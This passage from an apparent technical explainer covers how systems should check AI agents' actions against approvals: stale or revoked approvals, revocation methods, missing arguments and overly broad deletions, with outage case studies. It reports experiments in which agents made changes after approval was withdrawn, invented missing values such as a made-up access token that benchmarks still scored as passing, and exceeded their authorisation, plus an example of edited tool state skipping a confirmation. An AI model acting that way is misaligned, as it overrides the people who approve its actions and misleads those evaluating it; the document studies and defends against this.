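Suppose someone gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket when the ticket is at version 7. After the ticket moves to version 8, someone gives approval 4 for the same change and later revokes it, but nobody revokes approval 3. A checker that handles each kind of evidence separately first looks for a live grant and finds approval 3. It then looks for a premise that matches the current ticket and finds the one that came with approval 4, which names version 8. Both pieces of evidence are authentic and current, so the checker lets the change through. Yet no live approval covers version 8, because approval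 3 was for version 7 and approval 4 was revoked.

The mistake comes down to the order of two logical quantifiers. Writing J for a justification and s for a kind of evidence, the two rules are:

```
correct:  there is one J such that, for every s, J's evidence for s is valid
wrong:    for every s, there is some J whose evidence for s is valid
```

To prevent this, each service signs its evidence together with the identifier of the justification it belongs to, so that the checker can reject evidence mixed from different justifications. The correct rule still allows an action that has lost one approval if another complete justification remains, as when two managers approve the same refund and one withdraws. Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that any justification the rule accepts carries a live approval given at the current version. The proof assumes that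 the services issue evidence honestly, that identifiers are unique, and that the policy requires a premise. The mixing error appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, so there is no evidence yet of how often it happens in practice.

The broader problem is better documented. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for faults that vendors had fixed in three agent products, Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12, nothing had changed since the approval, and the product did something the approval did not cover. In the other five, an approval remained in force after a change that should have ended it. In one, a user approved running a script, and the product ran it after someone had rewritten its contents. In another, a queued action went ahead although the operator had tightened the policy.

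Only those five bear directly on the dispute about rechecking. Comparing the request with a sufficiently exact approval deals with most of the rest. The sample cannot show how common either fault is, because the author classified the advisories and 13 of them concern OpenClaw.

### Why the agent cannot do the checking

A cheaper idea would be to tell the agent about the rule and let it check for itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 18 tasks with five models. The prompt stated that the agent could make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. Some agents got no signal, some got a notice, and some had a tool for looking up the current status. The table counts runs in which the agent completed the task through an unauthorised change:

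| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused many of the requests. The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice, but only GPT regularly used the status tool. It checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12. Even an agent that checks regularly can't respond to a withdrawal that comes after its last check.

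Ordinary measures of success miss the problem. In three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, four of the models made every change whose approval had just lapsed. The benchmark's scorer still gave them full marks because it checked only the final database.

A coding experiment shows the effect of the check at the sink. Agents fixed bugs in a software library and published the result. After an agent had read its approval to publish to production, the release service silently revoked it. One version of the publishing step checked only that the code repository was in the expected state. It applied all 12 of the revoked production writes from GPT, Fable and Sonnet, and the code passed its tests every time. A version that also checked the approval applied none. In 11 of those 12 runs, the agent then published to a staging site, a fallback that the instructions had named and for which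 it had a separate approval.

LangChain, the library for building agents mentioned earlier, shows the approver a pending action, waits, and then runs the action without checking again for changes, so the model has no chance to detect one. In 23 runs where something changed during the wait, the unmodified software made 28 unauthorised writes. In matching runs, the check Santos-Grueiro added refused all 28.

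The agent's own actions can also make an approval stale. All five models grouped two changes to a ticket, both approved at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second no longer had a valid approval, but LangChain applied it anyway.

These zeros are partly guaranteed by the test's design, because the protected sinks enforce the same rule that the author used to label the outcomes. They show that software can enforce the rule in real frameworks without blocking the authorised changes. Compared with a simpler program that made the same authorisation checks, Santos-Grueiro's general-purpose checker added only 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the typical time for the admission check, and less than a millisecond on average to a complete path of about 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures therefore measure the delay added by using a reusable checker, and exclude most of the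 time taken by the authorisation checks themselves.

### Refusing without deciding

When the policy engine approves the refund, it records in the artefact the facts its decision depended on, such as the manager's approval and the version of the charge. Before paying, the executor gets the current values from the services that own them and compares them with the recorded ones. It pays if they match; otherwise it refuses and sends the request back to the policy engine for a new decision. The executor never approves anything itself, so it carries out only actions that the policy engine allowed.

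This answers most of the objections to a second decision. The executor doesn't need the ticket or the customer's history, because it only looks up facts that the artefact names. It cannot turn a refusal into a permission, because without an artefact it has nothing to compare. The policy-version check is limited in the same way. In Das's draft, the sink refuses the action if the policy versions differ at all, without checking whether the new rules would also allow it.

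Shu (2026), in *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents*, tested how much the executor has to compare. The test used 10,302 actions proposed by an agent and simulated a change after approval in most of them, which left 4,403 invalid and 5,899 valid. Checking only at approval let through every invalid action. Comparing only the action at commit let through 60.5% of the invalid actions, and comparing only the surrounding facts, such as the policy version and the state of the approval, let through 39.0%. Comparing both stopped every invalid action and kept every valid one. The changes were synthetic, so the percentages are weak evidence about real systems, but the results show that neither comparison can replace the other.

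A simple comparison doesn't work well for some facts. Suppose the shop caps refunds at 1,000 dollars a day and has paid out 940. The policy engine approves one refund of 40 dollars and another of 30. Each fits under the cap alone, but together they bring the total to 1,010. Once one is paid, *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* calls the other's approval stale, because another operation changed the budget between the decision and the effect. Requiring the total to be exactly 940 at commit would prevent the overspend, but it would also block the second refund if anyone else had been refunded even a dollar since its approval.

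The artefact can instead carry the condition that today's total plus this refund must not exceed 1,000. Although checking this resembles a policy decision, the policy engine still sets the policy, because it chose the condition and the executor can use it only to refuse the refund. As with redemption, the system has to check and update the total in one indivisible step. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) assigns this step to the service that maintains the budget, which has to keep the decision valid until the effect commits.

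An action with several approvals is another borderline case. Santos-Grueiro's checker can switch to a second manager's approval when the first lapses, which may look like a fresh decision. The switch is safe because the second manager approved the same refund. A simpler executor could refuse and request a new artefact from the policy engine, which would add a short delay.

### The price of checking

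Every fact the executor has to look up depends on another service that can be down. If the approval service doesn't respond, the executor cannot tell whether the approval still stands, and under this rule it has to refuse. If it consults five services that fail independently and are each available 99.9% of the time, about one refund in 200 will run into an outage. A customer can usually wait an hour for a $40 refund, but refusal is harder to accept when the action is urgent, such as cutting an intruder off from a server. Santos-Grueiro did not test outages of the services that supply the evidence, so their practical effect is unknown.

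The executor will also refuse some actions that are still fine. In the LangChain tests, the approval covered the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never read caused three or four refusals for each model. Checking narrower facts reduces these refusals. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, a counter covering a whole service blocked all nine harmless cases, while evidence about only the facts relevant to each action blocked none. For the refund, the artefact should therefore name the version of the charge rather than the version of the shop's whole account.

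In an early version of Shu's design, the check compared the internal identifier of the authorisation record. Another component sometimes regenerated that record with the same content but a new identifier, so the check refused actions whose authority had not changed.

The more serious weakness is that the check misses changes to facts nobody listed. If a colleague compensates the customer by bank transfer and the artefact lists only the state of the charge, every comparison succeeds and the customer gets the money twice. Shu measured this with 2,560 simulated attacks from the test suite of another design, Zheng and Yang's *CONTINUITY* (2026). The check that had stopped every invalid action in Shu's own test let through 25% of these attacks, mostly because they changed facts outside its list, such as where a piece of data had come from.

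CONTINUITY stopped all 2,560. But when Santos-Grueiro ran it unmodified on a different case, it accepted a permit issued for version 7 of a ticket after the ticket had reached version 8. Each design does well on the facts its authors thought of, so a perfect score on their own tests is weak evidence that their list of facts is complete.

Zheng and Yang give an example of a fact that is easy to miss, which is whether a bank account belongs to the approved merchant. A policy engine approves a payment to "merchant 9", and a later component looks up the merchant's account. If that component is faulty or compromised, it can supply an attacker's account. A permit issued after that will match the attacker's payment, so a final check of the permit will pass. Zheng and Yang therefore require a signed statement from a trusted directory that the account belongs to the merchant, which makes the executor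 depend on the directory being right. Checking the chain of evidence took a median of 4.21 milliseconds.

### Short expiry, lookup or reservation

When someone withdraws an approval, the news has to reach the executor somehow. Designers have three main options, which they can combine:

| Method | How long a withdrawn approval can still work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | Until the artefact expires | Frequent renewal |
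| Revocation lookup | From the lookup until the effect | A network call, and refusals during outages |
| Reservation | Until the reservation expires | The target service has to cooperate |

Short expiry is the simplest option, because the executor needs only a clock. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) suggests a lifetime of about five minutes, with agents refreshing their tokens as they expire. But *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) points out that exposure grows with the agent's speed multiplied by the token's lifetime. At ten actions a second, a reusable five-minute token permits up to 3,000 actions after someone has withdrawn it. Limiting the number of operations caps the damage at any speed. A single-use artefact has this limit built in, although an agent holding a hundred unused artefacts can still take a hundred actions.

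With a lookup, the executor checks with the approval service whether the approval still stands. *Provable Authority* (2026) stresses that a signature and an expiry date cannot show this. It allows either a live answer or a signed status record whose maximum age depends on the source and the risk of the transaction. A shop could accept a five-minute-old record for a 40-dollar refund and require a live answer for a 4,000-dollar one.

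A lookup protects only the actions that go through it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) warns that a token may already have been used to create another token, start a long-running job, or authorise a prepared action that will run without checking the token again. Revoking the original token then stops only some of the resulting activity.

Even a live answer can be out of date by the time the payment goes through. Santos-Grueiro tested this with an approval service and a ticket service that had no shared transaction. A conditional write, which the ticket service applies only if the ticket is still at the expected version, missed every withdrawal, because withdrawing an approval does not change the ticket. Looking up the approval first caught withdrawals made before the lookup but missed those made after it.

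A reservation closes that gap by moving a little authority to the target service. Just before the action, the approval service checks that the approval is live and issues the reservation, a single-use permit for the exact effect with a version number and a short lifetime. The target service uses up the reservation in the same transaction as the write. Withdrawing the approval does not cancel a reservation already issued, so the withdrawal may take effect late, by at most the reservation's lifetime plus twice the largest clock error. With a lifetime of one second and clocks accurate to a millisecond, the maximum delay is 1.002 seconds.

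The lifetime has to be long enough for the work. When sixteen workers wrote to different tickets from cloud machines, about 96% of writes finished within a 100-millisecond lifetime and almost all within a 300-millisecond one. On a desktop where all the workers shared one client process, almost none finished within 100 milliseconds. When all sixteen tried to change the same ticket, only one succeeded whatever the lifetime, because after the first write the ticket's version no longer matched the version in the other reservations.

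A shop can use reservations with its own database, but it cannot make an outside payment provider accept them. For the refund, the practical choice is probably a short expiry plus a lookup just before the call. That leaves a gap of perhaps a fraction of a second in which a manager can withdraw the approval and the customer still gets the money.

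## Refusing to fill in missing arguments

Suppose the manager's approval still stands, but the request names charge ch_81 without giving an amount. The executor could look up the charge, find that the customer paid 40 dollars, and refund all of it. That would often be right, but it is argument inference, which means supplying a value missing from the authorised request. If the shop limits refunds, the policy engine cannot have applied the limit to an unstated amount.

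Missing values can be guessed before or after approval. Before approval, the agent may invent an amount, and once the policy engine has approved it, the executor cannot distinguish it from a real one. After approval, the executor's own code, a payment library or the payment provider may fill in a missing value, as in the earlier example of the missing currency. The executor can prevent most of these later guesses by refusing incomplete requests.

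### Four kinds of gap

| Gap | Example | What the executor does | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing required value | The refund has no amount | Refuses | `missing_argument` |
| Omitted optional value with a default | The refund has no currency, and the provider would use the account's usual one | Refuses, unless the field is on a short list of harmless ones | `unresolved_default` |
| Ambiguous name | The request names "Maria Silva", and the shop has two customers called that | Refuses names and accepts only unique identifiers | `ambiguous_reference` |
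| Wrong type | The amount is the text "40.00" instead of the whole number 4000 | Refuses without converting it | `type_mismatch` |

An executor should require every field that changes an action's effect, even if the provider makes that field optional. Providers call a field optional if callers may leave it out, whether or not its value matters. Suppose a provider refunds the whole charge when a request has no amount. An executor that copies the provider's rules will accept a request without an amount, and the provider will issue a full refund. The executor should leave a field optional only if it doesn't change the effect, such as the language of the response.

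With an ambiguous name, the temptation is to pick the most recent or most likely match. Even a name that matches one customer today may match two by the time the executor runs, so the agent has to find the identifier before approval. (A filter that deliberately selects many objects raises a different problem, which belongs to the next section.)

Silent conversion is the least visible of the four. JavaScript's `parseInt` function turns the text "40.00" into 40. If the provider counts in cents, the customer gets 40 cents. JavaScript also converts empty text to zero in some contexts. The digest check does not catch a conversion that happens after it.

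No standard defines the error names in the table. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the common interface between agents and tools. *Key Changes* lists its July 2026 revisions, which extend the general code for invalid parameters (-32602) to cover resources that do not exist. The agent can't tell from such a broad code what to fix, so the executor should add the specific error, the field and the expected type. It should probably not suggest a value, since an agent that has lost track of the amount is likely to copy whatever it sees.

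Like the earlier checks, all four belong before redemption.

### How often models guess

For *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), ten volunteers wrote 1,000 instructions for 100 real web services. Of the faulty instructions, 56% lacked information that the call needed and 11.3% contained a reference with several possible meanings, such as a film title shared by several versions. The researchers then introduced such faults by hand into 200 sound instructions to create a test called NoisyToolBench. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, GPT-4o asked the right question in 52% of cases with missing information and 18% of those with ambiguous references. A prompt telling it to ask when something was unclear raised these to 90% and 80%. *Learning to Ask* attributes models' guessing to training on next-word prediction, though its experiments don't isolate that cause.

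A year later, in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) removed one value from requests that a model had previously handled correctly. Across four models, the new calls contained values that did not match the task in 42% to 59% of runs. The models left out needed information in only 3% to 10% of runs, so they mostly filled the gap. Some of these errors would have happened anyway. When the researchers changed only the style of field names in the tools' output, the rate of wrong values was between 1% and 20%, depending on the model.

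The same study tested false types in the tools' documentation. The models then produced values that broke the specification in 20.5% to 24% of runs. Xiong and colleagues recommend a type check that stops the call and reports the error, as in the last row of the table above.

Newer models vary enormously. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, used 200 conversations in which the user leaves out a required value and supplies it one turn later. They recorded whether the model asked a question at any point, and whether the conversation passed the benchmark's own test:

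| Model | Asked | Passed the benchmark's test |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5 | 97.5% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 85.0% | 39.5% |
| gpt-5.4 | 44.0% | 41.5% |
| xLAM-2-70b | 8.5% | 74.5% |

xLAM-2-70b, a model trained specially for calling tools, asked for missing values least often and scored highest. The benchmark skips the turn with the missing value and compares only the state at later turns. In one of the paper's examples, a model made up the access token "my_token", got the real value a turn later, and passed. A team that chooses a model by these scores may choose one that guesses. The later gpt-5.4 asked less than half as often as gpt-5, so a team can't assume that an upgrade will reduce guessing.

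How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness, the program that assembles the model's context and runs its tools. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, each in a complete version and six versions with something vague or missing, for 20,160 runs in all. Agents asked for clarification in 26.6% of the incomplete runs in one harness, NullClaw, but in only 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. When key inputs or sources were missing, the share of runs that finished the task within its rules fell from 76.5% to 19.4%.

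*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports that when agents worked on live infrastructure with underspecified instructions, 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary on what the agent should have done. The agents' actions were much worse when the target was unclear. Letting an agent state its assumption and carry on may not solve this. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of research agents, found that stated assumptions did not guarantee better answers, and that most of the time the agents did not notice that anything was missing.

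### Why a guess passes validation

Ordinary validation checks a request against the tool's schema, which might require the amount to be a positive whole number and the currency to be one of a fixed list. An invented amount of 4000 passes as easily as the correct 2500, because the schema specifies a value's form but not its origin. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) uses the term "functional hallucination" for such calls, which are well formed but do the wrong thing.

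Checking that the object exists helps only a little. In an example from *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a user asks to add a company's shares to a watchlist without naming the company. The model chooses Apple, looks up the symbol and adds AAPL. Every lookup succeeds because Apple is a real company. When the user then names Zeta Corp, the model adds that too but leaves Apple on the list.

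Strict schemas can even encourage guessing. If the amount is compulsory and the agent has to produce a valid request, an agent that doesn't know the amount has to make one up. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026) rightly instructs the model never to invent missing identifiers, amounts or dates, and to use only evidence from the user's request or earlier results. But the same set-up forces the model to call the function, which leaves it little room to ask for missing information.

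A better proposal format would let the agent mark a field as unknown and would require a source for every other value, such as "amount, from the record of charge ch_81". The policy engine can then read the record itself and compare it with the proposed value. This check is necessary because an agent that can invent an amount can also invent its source.

### A blank field at Google Cloud

Software fills in missing arguments even when no language model is involved. In May 2024 UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with about 615,000 members (Capital Brief), lost its systems for a week, according to Data Center Dynamics. UniSuper and Google blamed "an inadvertent misconfiguration" in a joint statement (UniSuper, 2024) but gave no details. Google Cloud explained the cause two weeks later in *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024).

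In early 2023, Google's operators used an internal tool to set up one of UniSuper's private clouds, a block of computing capacity reserved for a single customer, and left one parameter blank. The system filled it with a default that nobody involved knew about, a fixed one-year term, and automatically deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper got no warning because Google's system sent warnings only for deletions that a customer had requested. Backups in Google's storage service survived, and these and third-party backup software helped the two companies restore everything over several days of round-the-clock work.

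People left the field blank and deterministic code supplied the value, with no AI involved. Google Cloud also reports that the operators followed its internal control procedures, which did not catch the problem. Google has since retired the tool, checked its other private clouds for the same fault and corrected the deletion behaviour.

An executor that rejected requests with missing fields would have stopped this one, provided that its schema included the term. But the default was unknown, so whoever wrote the schema might have left out the field too. Because the deletion came a year after the field was left blank, a check straight after setup would have found a healthy system unless it read back the complete configuration.

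### Computing a value without inventing it

Some values cannot be known when the user gives the instruction. Someone who wants to pay off a quarter of a credit card balance, for example, may not know the balance. Requiring every argument to be a fixed number at approval would rule out this task. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by authorising a formula. Its system, PAuth, is an alternative to OAuth, the usual way for a user to let one program act on an account held with another. OAuth's ordinary permissions can allow transfers but can't limit them to "a quarter of my balance".

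In their main example, the user writes that if the balance on a Citi credit card is over 1,000 dollars, the agent should pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account. The user signs this text, and the system sends it to both banks. Each bank works out for itself which calls to expect. A language model at the bank translates the text into a small program in a restricted language, and ordinary code then reduces the program to a "slice", which contains only what determines one particular call. Chase's slice amounts to this:

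```
call:       transfer from the user's Chase account to the user's Citi card
amount:     balance / 4
condition:  balance > 1000
balance:    must come from Citi, with Citi's signature
```

The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns a balance of 1,200 dollars in a signed envelope, a record that ties the number to the query that produced it. The agent passes the envelope to Chase with a request to pay 300 dollars. Chase checks Citi's signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, and divides it by 4 to get 300. The request matches, so Chase makes the payment. If the agent asks for 301 dollars or names another recipient, Chase asks the user whether to go ahead. The agent can't alter the balance because it can't produce Citi's signature.

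This is computation rather than inference because the user authorised the formula and a named source supplied each input. If a value depends on something that no server can verify, such as a model's reading of a contacts file, PAuth gives the slice a placeholder that no actual value can match, so the call always goes to the user.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 altered or unrelated calls. It allowed every task whose description was complete and blocked all 634 calls. These results are strong, but the conditions were favourable because the researchers wrote the complete descriptions themselves. PAuth also relies on a language model to translate each description correctly. Four models did so on every task they were given, though three were tested on only part of the set. Sharma and colleagues argue that a mistranslation would usually block a legitimate call, since a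 bad call gets through only if it happens to match the faulty rule. PAuth also doesn't handle a balance that changes between the reading and the payment. They leave that to the banks because, they say, the user's instruction doesn't settle which balance was meant.

An executor could use the same idea without containing a language model. The policy engine would put the formula and the source of each input in the artefact, and the executor would do the arithmetic. The formula has to include a rounding rule, because a quarter of $1,201.01 is $300.2525. A maximum would also be sensible, since a person who approves "a quarter of the balance" hasn't seen the actual amount.

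### Asking for the missing value

A value that is neither in the request nor computable from it must come from a source with the authority to supply it. For the amount of a refund, that could be the customer's own message, the record of the charge, or a written shop rule such as "refund broken items in full". The agent can gather the value, and the policy engine can compare it with the source. A value the user supplies may still be wrong, so a charge number from a customer needs checking against the shop's records. Of the faulty instructions that Wang and colleagues collected from volunteers, 17.3% contained incorrect information.

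MCP now has a standard way for a tool to ask. Before July 2026, a tool that needed more information sent a question back to the agent's software while the original call stayed open. Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the tool instead ends the call with a result of type "input_required". For the refund, it might look like this:

```
{"resultType": "input_required",
 "inputRequests": {"refund_amount": {
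   "method": "elicitation/create",
   "params": {"mode": "form",
     "message": "How many cents should we refund on ch_81?",
     "requestedSchema": {"type": "object",
       "properties": {"amount": {"type": "integer"}},
       "required": ["amount"]}}}},
 "requestState": "(protected data)"}
```

The client, the program that connects the agent to the tool, collects the answer and resends the original request with the answer attached. It also returns the `requestState` field unchanged, so the tool can continue without having stored anything. If the answer is still incomplete, the tool should ask again instead of returning an error. Körbächer (2026), in *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests*, points out that the protocol does not limit the number of rounds, so the tool has to do so itself. Körbächer also recommends that the tool refuse cleanly when a destructive operation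 needs an answer that the client cannot provide.

A tool can ask the user for a missing argument through "elicitation", or ask the client's language model through "sampling". With sampling, a missing amount could come back as another guess, properly formatted. The July revision deprecates sampling, but it still works for now. A tool that issues refunds should use only elicitation, and even then the client's message doesn't show that a person typed the number.

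The protected state doesn't settle this either. The Model Context Protocol requires tools to treat the returned state as if an attacker controlled it, and to protect it from changes wherever it affects authorisation. It recommends tying the state to the user, a short expiry time and a digest of the original arguments. In Körbächer's example of unprotected state, a tool waiting for permission to delete three files gets back an edited state that skips the confirmation step and names a system password file. But a digest of the original arguments covers only the incomplete request, so it doesn't include the new amount.

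A value supplied after approval therefore needs new authorisation. Suppose the policy engine approved a refund on ch_81 with no amount, and the user then answers 40,000 cents ($400). The completed request no longer matches the old artefact. If the executor attached the answer to the old approval, the policy engine would never have compared the amount with the shop's limit. The completed request has to go back to the policy engine for a new artefact, and someone should revoke the old one or let it expire.

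Asking for missing arguments before approval is simpler. The tool the agent calls can return "input_required" while preparing the proposal, so only complete requests reach the policy engine. The executor then has to refuse only when the earlier steps miss a gap.

### What refusals cost

Refusals can be irritating, especially when the missing value seems obvious. Xiong and colleagues found cases where removing a value did no harm because the rest of the request still implied it. For example, a request that mentions the Japanese language hardly needs the code "ja". Models can also ask far too many questions. When Wang and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 to ask when needed, one search-based set-up averaged nine unnecessary questions per ambiguous instruction. Sharma and colleagues argue that users who face a stream of confirmations switch on automatic approval, so the questions no longer protect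 anyone.

There is less evidence that refusing stops agents from finishing their work. Zhao and colleagues replaced unwarranted calls with a fixed message declining to act, then continued the conversation as usual, with the missing item supplied. Across six models and two kinds of missing item (a value or a whole function), accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by up to 13 percentage points, and was unchanged in the other. When they instead withdrew a suspicious call and told the model to respond without a tool, accuracy fell in 11 of the 12.

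The fixed message appeared only at the turn where the benchmark's answers showed that a call was wrong, while the other version acted on the first suspicious call. For the five open models, only 11% to 49% of that version's interventions came at the right turn. Refusing legitimate calls caused much of the damage. An executor has an advantage with empty fields, which it can detect with certainty, but it can't be certain whether the agent invented a value.

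In the study by Huang and colleagues, nobody answered the agents' questions. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal had been missing, from 19.4% to 29.1% when inputs had been missing, and only from zero to 3.2% when a restriction had been missing. The last gain was small because agents seldom asked about rules that nobody had mentioned, so those rules have to be in the policy engine.

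The system can avoid many of the questions by resolving defaults before approval. The policy engine can fill in the shop's defaults by fixed rules and show the approver the whole action: refund 40.00 US dollars on charge ch_81 (the full amount, from the charge record), to the original card (shop default), with an email to the customer (shop default). The approver makes one decision, and the artefact covers every value. The executor then sends each field explicitly, so the provider's defaults never apply.

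PAuth works in much the same way. As originally worded, 29 of its 100 tasks were too vague and triggered a question to the user. None did once the wording was complete. An agent can fill such gaps before the user submits the task, and PAuth highlights the filled-in values for the user to confirm. Users may give a long list of highlighted values no more attention than a stream of pop-ups, so it makes sense to highlight only those that affect money, recipients or deletion. For urgent work, a team can agree on complete templates in advance.

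The policy engine can show only the defaults it knows about, and a better approval screen cannot change that. If the payment provider adds an optional field with its own default, every request will omit that field and nobody will see the value that applies. Pinning the provider's API version postpones the problem until someone has read the changelog.

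## Refusing to act more widely than approved

A request can contain every argument, match its artefact exactly and still change more than anyone approved. A refund of ch_81 carries little of this risk because it names a single charge. The risk grows when a request describes its targets by a rule, such as "all inactive test accounts", or when the service that receives it takes further actions in response. In 12 of the 17 security advisories that Santos-Grueiro collected, the product did something outside the approval. The executor also can't rely on the agent's restraint. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents can exceed their authorisation without any attacker, simply because extra access looks useful.

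### The subset condition

Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, a study of how a coding agent handles approvals, gives a formal condition that also suits executors. Write c for the call and σ for the state of the environment when it runs. E(c, σ) is the set of effects the call then produces, and P is the set of effects the approval permits. The action stays within its scope if

```
E(c, σ) ⊆ P
```

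which means that every effect produced is also an effect permitted. Scope broadening is the production of any effect outside P. For "effect", the definition in *TraceGrant* (2026) works well: a change outside the agent that is observable, persistent or operationally consequential.

The digest in the artefact fixes c but not σ, so the same call can be within scope at ten o'clock and outside it at eleven. These are the usual causes:

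| Cause | Approved call | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wildcard | Delete files whose names start with "test" | "testimonials.csv" goes too |
| Empty filter | Delete records with a given label, where the label is blank | Every record goes |
| Recursive deletion | Delete the folder "old-builds" and its contents | So does an archive that a colleague moved there last week |
| Redirected file link | Empty the folder "cache" | "cache" is now a link to the live data, so the live data goes |
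| Triggered script | Mark an invoice as paid | The database also runs a script that notifies the supplier |

Filters that work by exclusion are just as open-ended. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) gave small open-weight models a shop's database, named the five tables the application used, and told the models to remove anything else. The list left out a backup copy of the orders. On three of the database systems, the agents destroyed protected rows in 81% to 83% of runs of this task.

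When an action has several targets, an executor has to check all of them. The target check in *AGATE* (2026), a defence for agents, passes a request if any one of the targets it extracts is approved. As the paper acknowledges, this does not establish that every recipient of a message is authorised.

The subset condition only prevents an executor from producing effects that weren't approved. An executor that deletes five of 12 approved accounts satisfies it, and so does one that does nothing. P must also specify how many times each effect may occur, because paying $40 twice produces the same effect twice.

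### An empty filter at Cloudflare

Cloudflare, which runs a large internet network, lets customers bring their own blocks of IP addresses, called prefixes, and announces them to the rest of the internet. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a failure in the company's automated removal of prefixes that customers no longer wanted. A new cleanup task queried an internal service for the prefixes awaiting deletion, but sent the flag `pending_delete` without a value. The service treated the blank value as a missing flag and returned every prefix. The task then started deleting them all, along with the settings that depended on them.

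An engineer stopped the faulty task after 50 minutes. By then, about 1,100 of the 4,306 prefixes that customers had brought had disappeared from the internet. The outage lasted just over six hours, most of it spent restoring settings. No language model was involved. The task was part of a programme to replace risky manual changes with safer automated ones. The test data did not reproduce the problem.

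Checking each deletion separately would probably not have helped, since each one named a real prefix and the mistake was in which prefixes were selected. Cloudflare plans to standardise the format of such flags and to add a circuit breaker that halts changes when they happen too fast or too broadly.

Google's *Criteria-based delete*, a guideline for designing programming interfaces, reduces the risk of accidentally deleting everything. It requires a filter in every request to delete by criteria, and suggests an explicit "*" for deleting everything. Google advises most services not to offer deletion by criteria, because users can easily lose a lot of data that way. One of its live services follows the filter rule by not allowing an empty filter in requests to purge records of user activity, according to Google Cloud's *Method* reference.

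### Twelve accounts or four thousand

Suppose the agent proposes to delete "inactive test accounts" from the shop's database:

```
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE type = 'test' AND last_login < '2026-06-01';
```

When the manager approves the statement, 12 accounts match. That night a colleague imports the customers of a shop the company has just bought. A setting left over from a trial run gives 3,988 of them the type "test", and their last logins were years ago. When the executor receives the request in the morning, it has all its arguments, the digest matches and the approval is still valid, but the statement would now delete 4,000 accounts.

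The first safeguard is to run the filter as a search before approval. The policy engine gets a list of 12 accounts and shows the manager the number and the names. For larger deletions, under Google's guideline, the service returns a count and a sample of about 100 names unless the caller explicitly asks it to delete. A sample that size should expose obvious mistakes. The list of accounts needs permanent identifiers that the database never reuses, because an email address or user name may later belong to someone else.

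The second safeguard is to put that list, or its digest, in the artefact and build the deletion from it. The imported accounts are then out of reach whatever their type. But one of the 12 customers may have started using their account again overnight, so the statement should keep the original conditions as well:

```
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE id IN (301, 302, ..., 312)
  AND type = 'test' AND last_login < '2026-06-01';
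-- 12 rows deleted:   COMMIT
-- any other number:  ROLLBACK
```

The last two lines are a further safeguard. The database deletes the rows provisionally and reports how many it deleted, and the executor makes the deletion permanent only if the number is 12. If account 307 logged in at midnight, the number is 11, so the executor undoes the deletion and asks for a new approval. If a bug in the executor drops the list from the statement, the number is 4,000 and the same check catches it. A count from an earlier preview may not be exact enough, since Google allows services to return an estimate.

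A cap on the number of affected objects is cruder, but it works when nobody knows the right number in advance. PostgREST, a program that makes a database available over the web, lets the caller set one. In an example from PostgREST's *Prefer Header*, a deletion with a cap of 10 matches 14 rows, and the server returns an error. An executor also has to ask for strict handling, because by default the server ignores the cap without warning.

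Microsoft's tool for copying a company's user directory to the cloud caps deletions by default. If one round of copying would delete more than 500 objects, the tool stops before deleting any and emails an administrator. The usual causes, a changed filter or a renamed organisational unit, resemble the accounts example. Microsoft advises companies that often make large deletions to raise the cap rather than switch it off.

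A cap of 500 deletions per request still allows 499 wrong ones, and it does not limit the total across a series of small requests. The executor therefore also needs a cap over time for this kind of action, such as 500 deletions a day, similar to Cloudflare's planned circuit breaker.

Engineers who manage cloud infrastructure already approve lists of changes in this way. Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, compares the configuration a team wants with what exists, and can save the necessary changes as a plan. HashiCorp tells users to apply the saved file "to perform exactly these actions". According to an answer on HashiCorp's forum, *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, the plan records an identifier and a serial number for the state it was based on. Terraform applies the plan only if both match the latest state. This check protects only runners that apply the saved file, and the InfoQ runner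 did not apply one.

### A mistyped argument at Amazon

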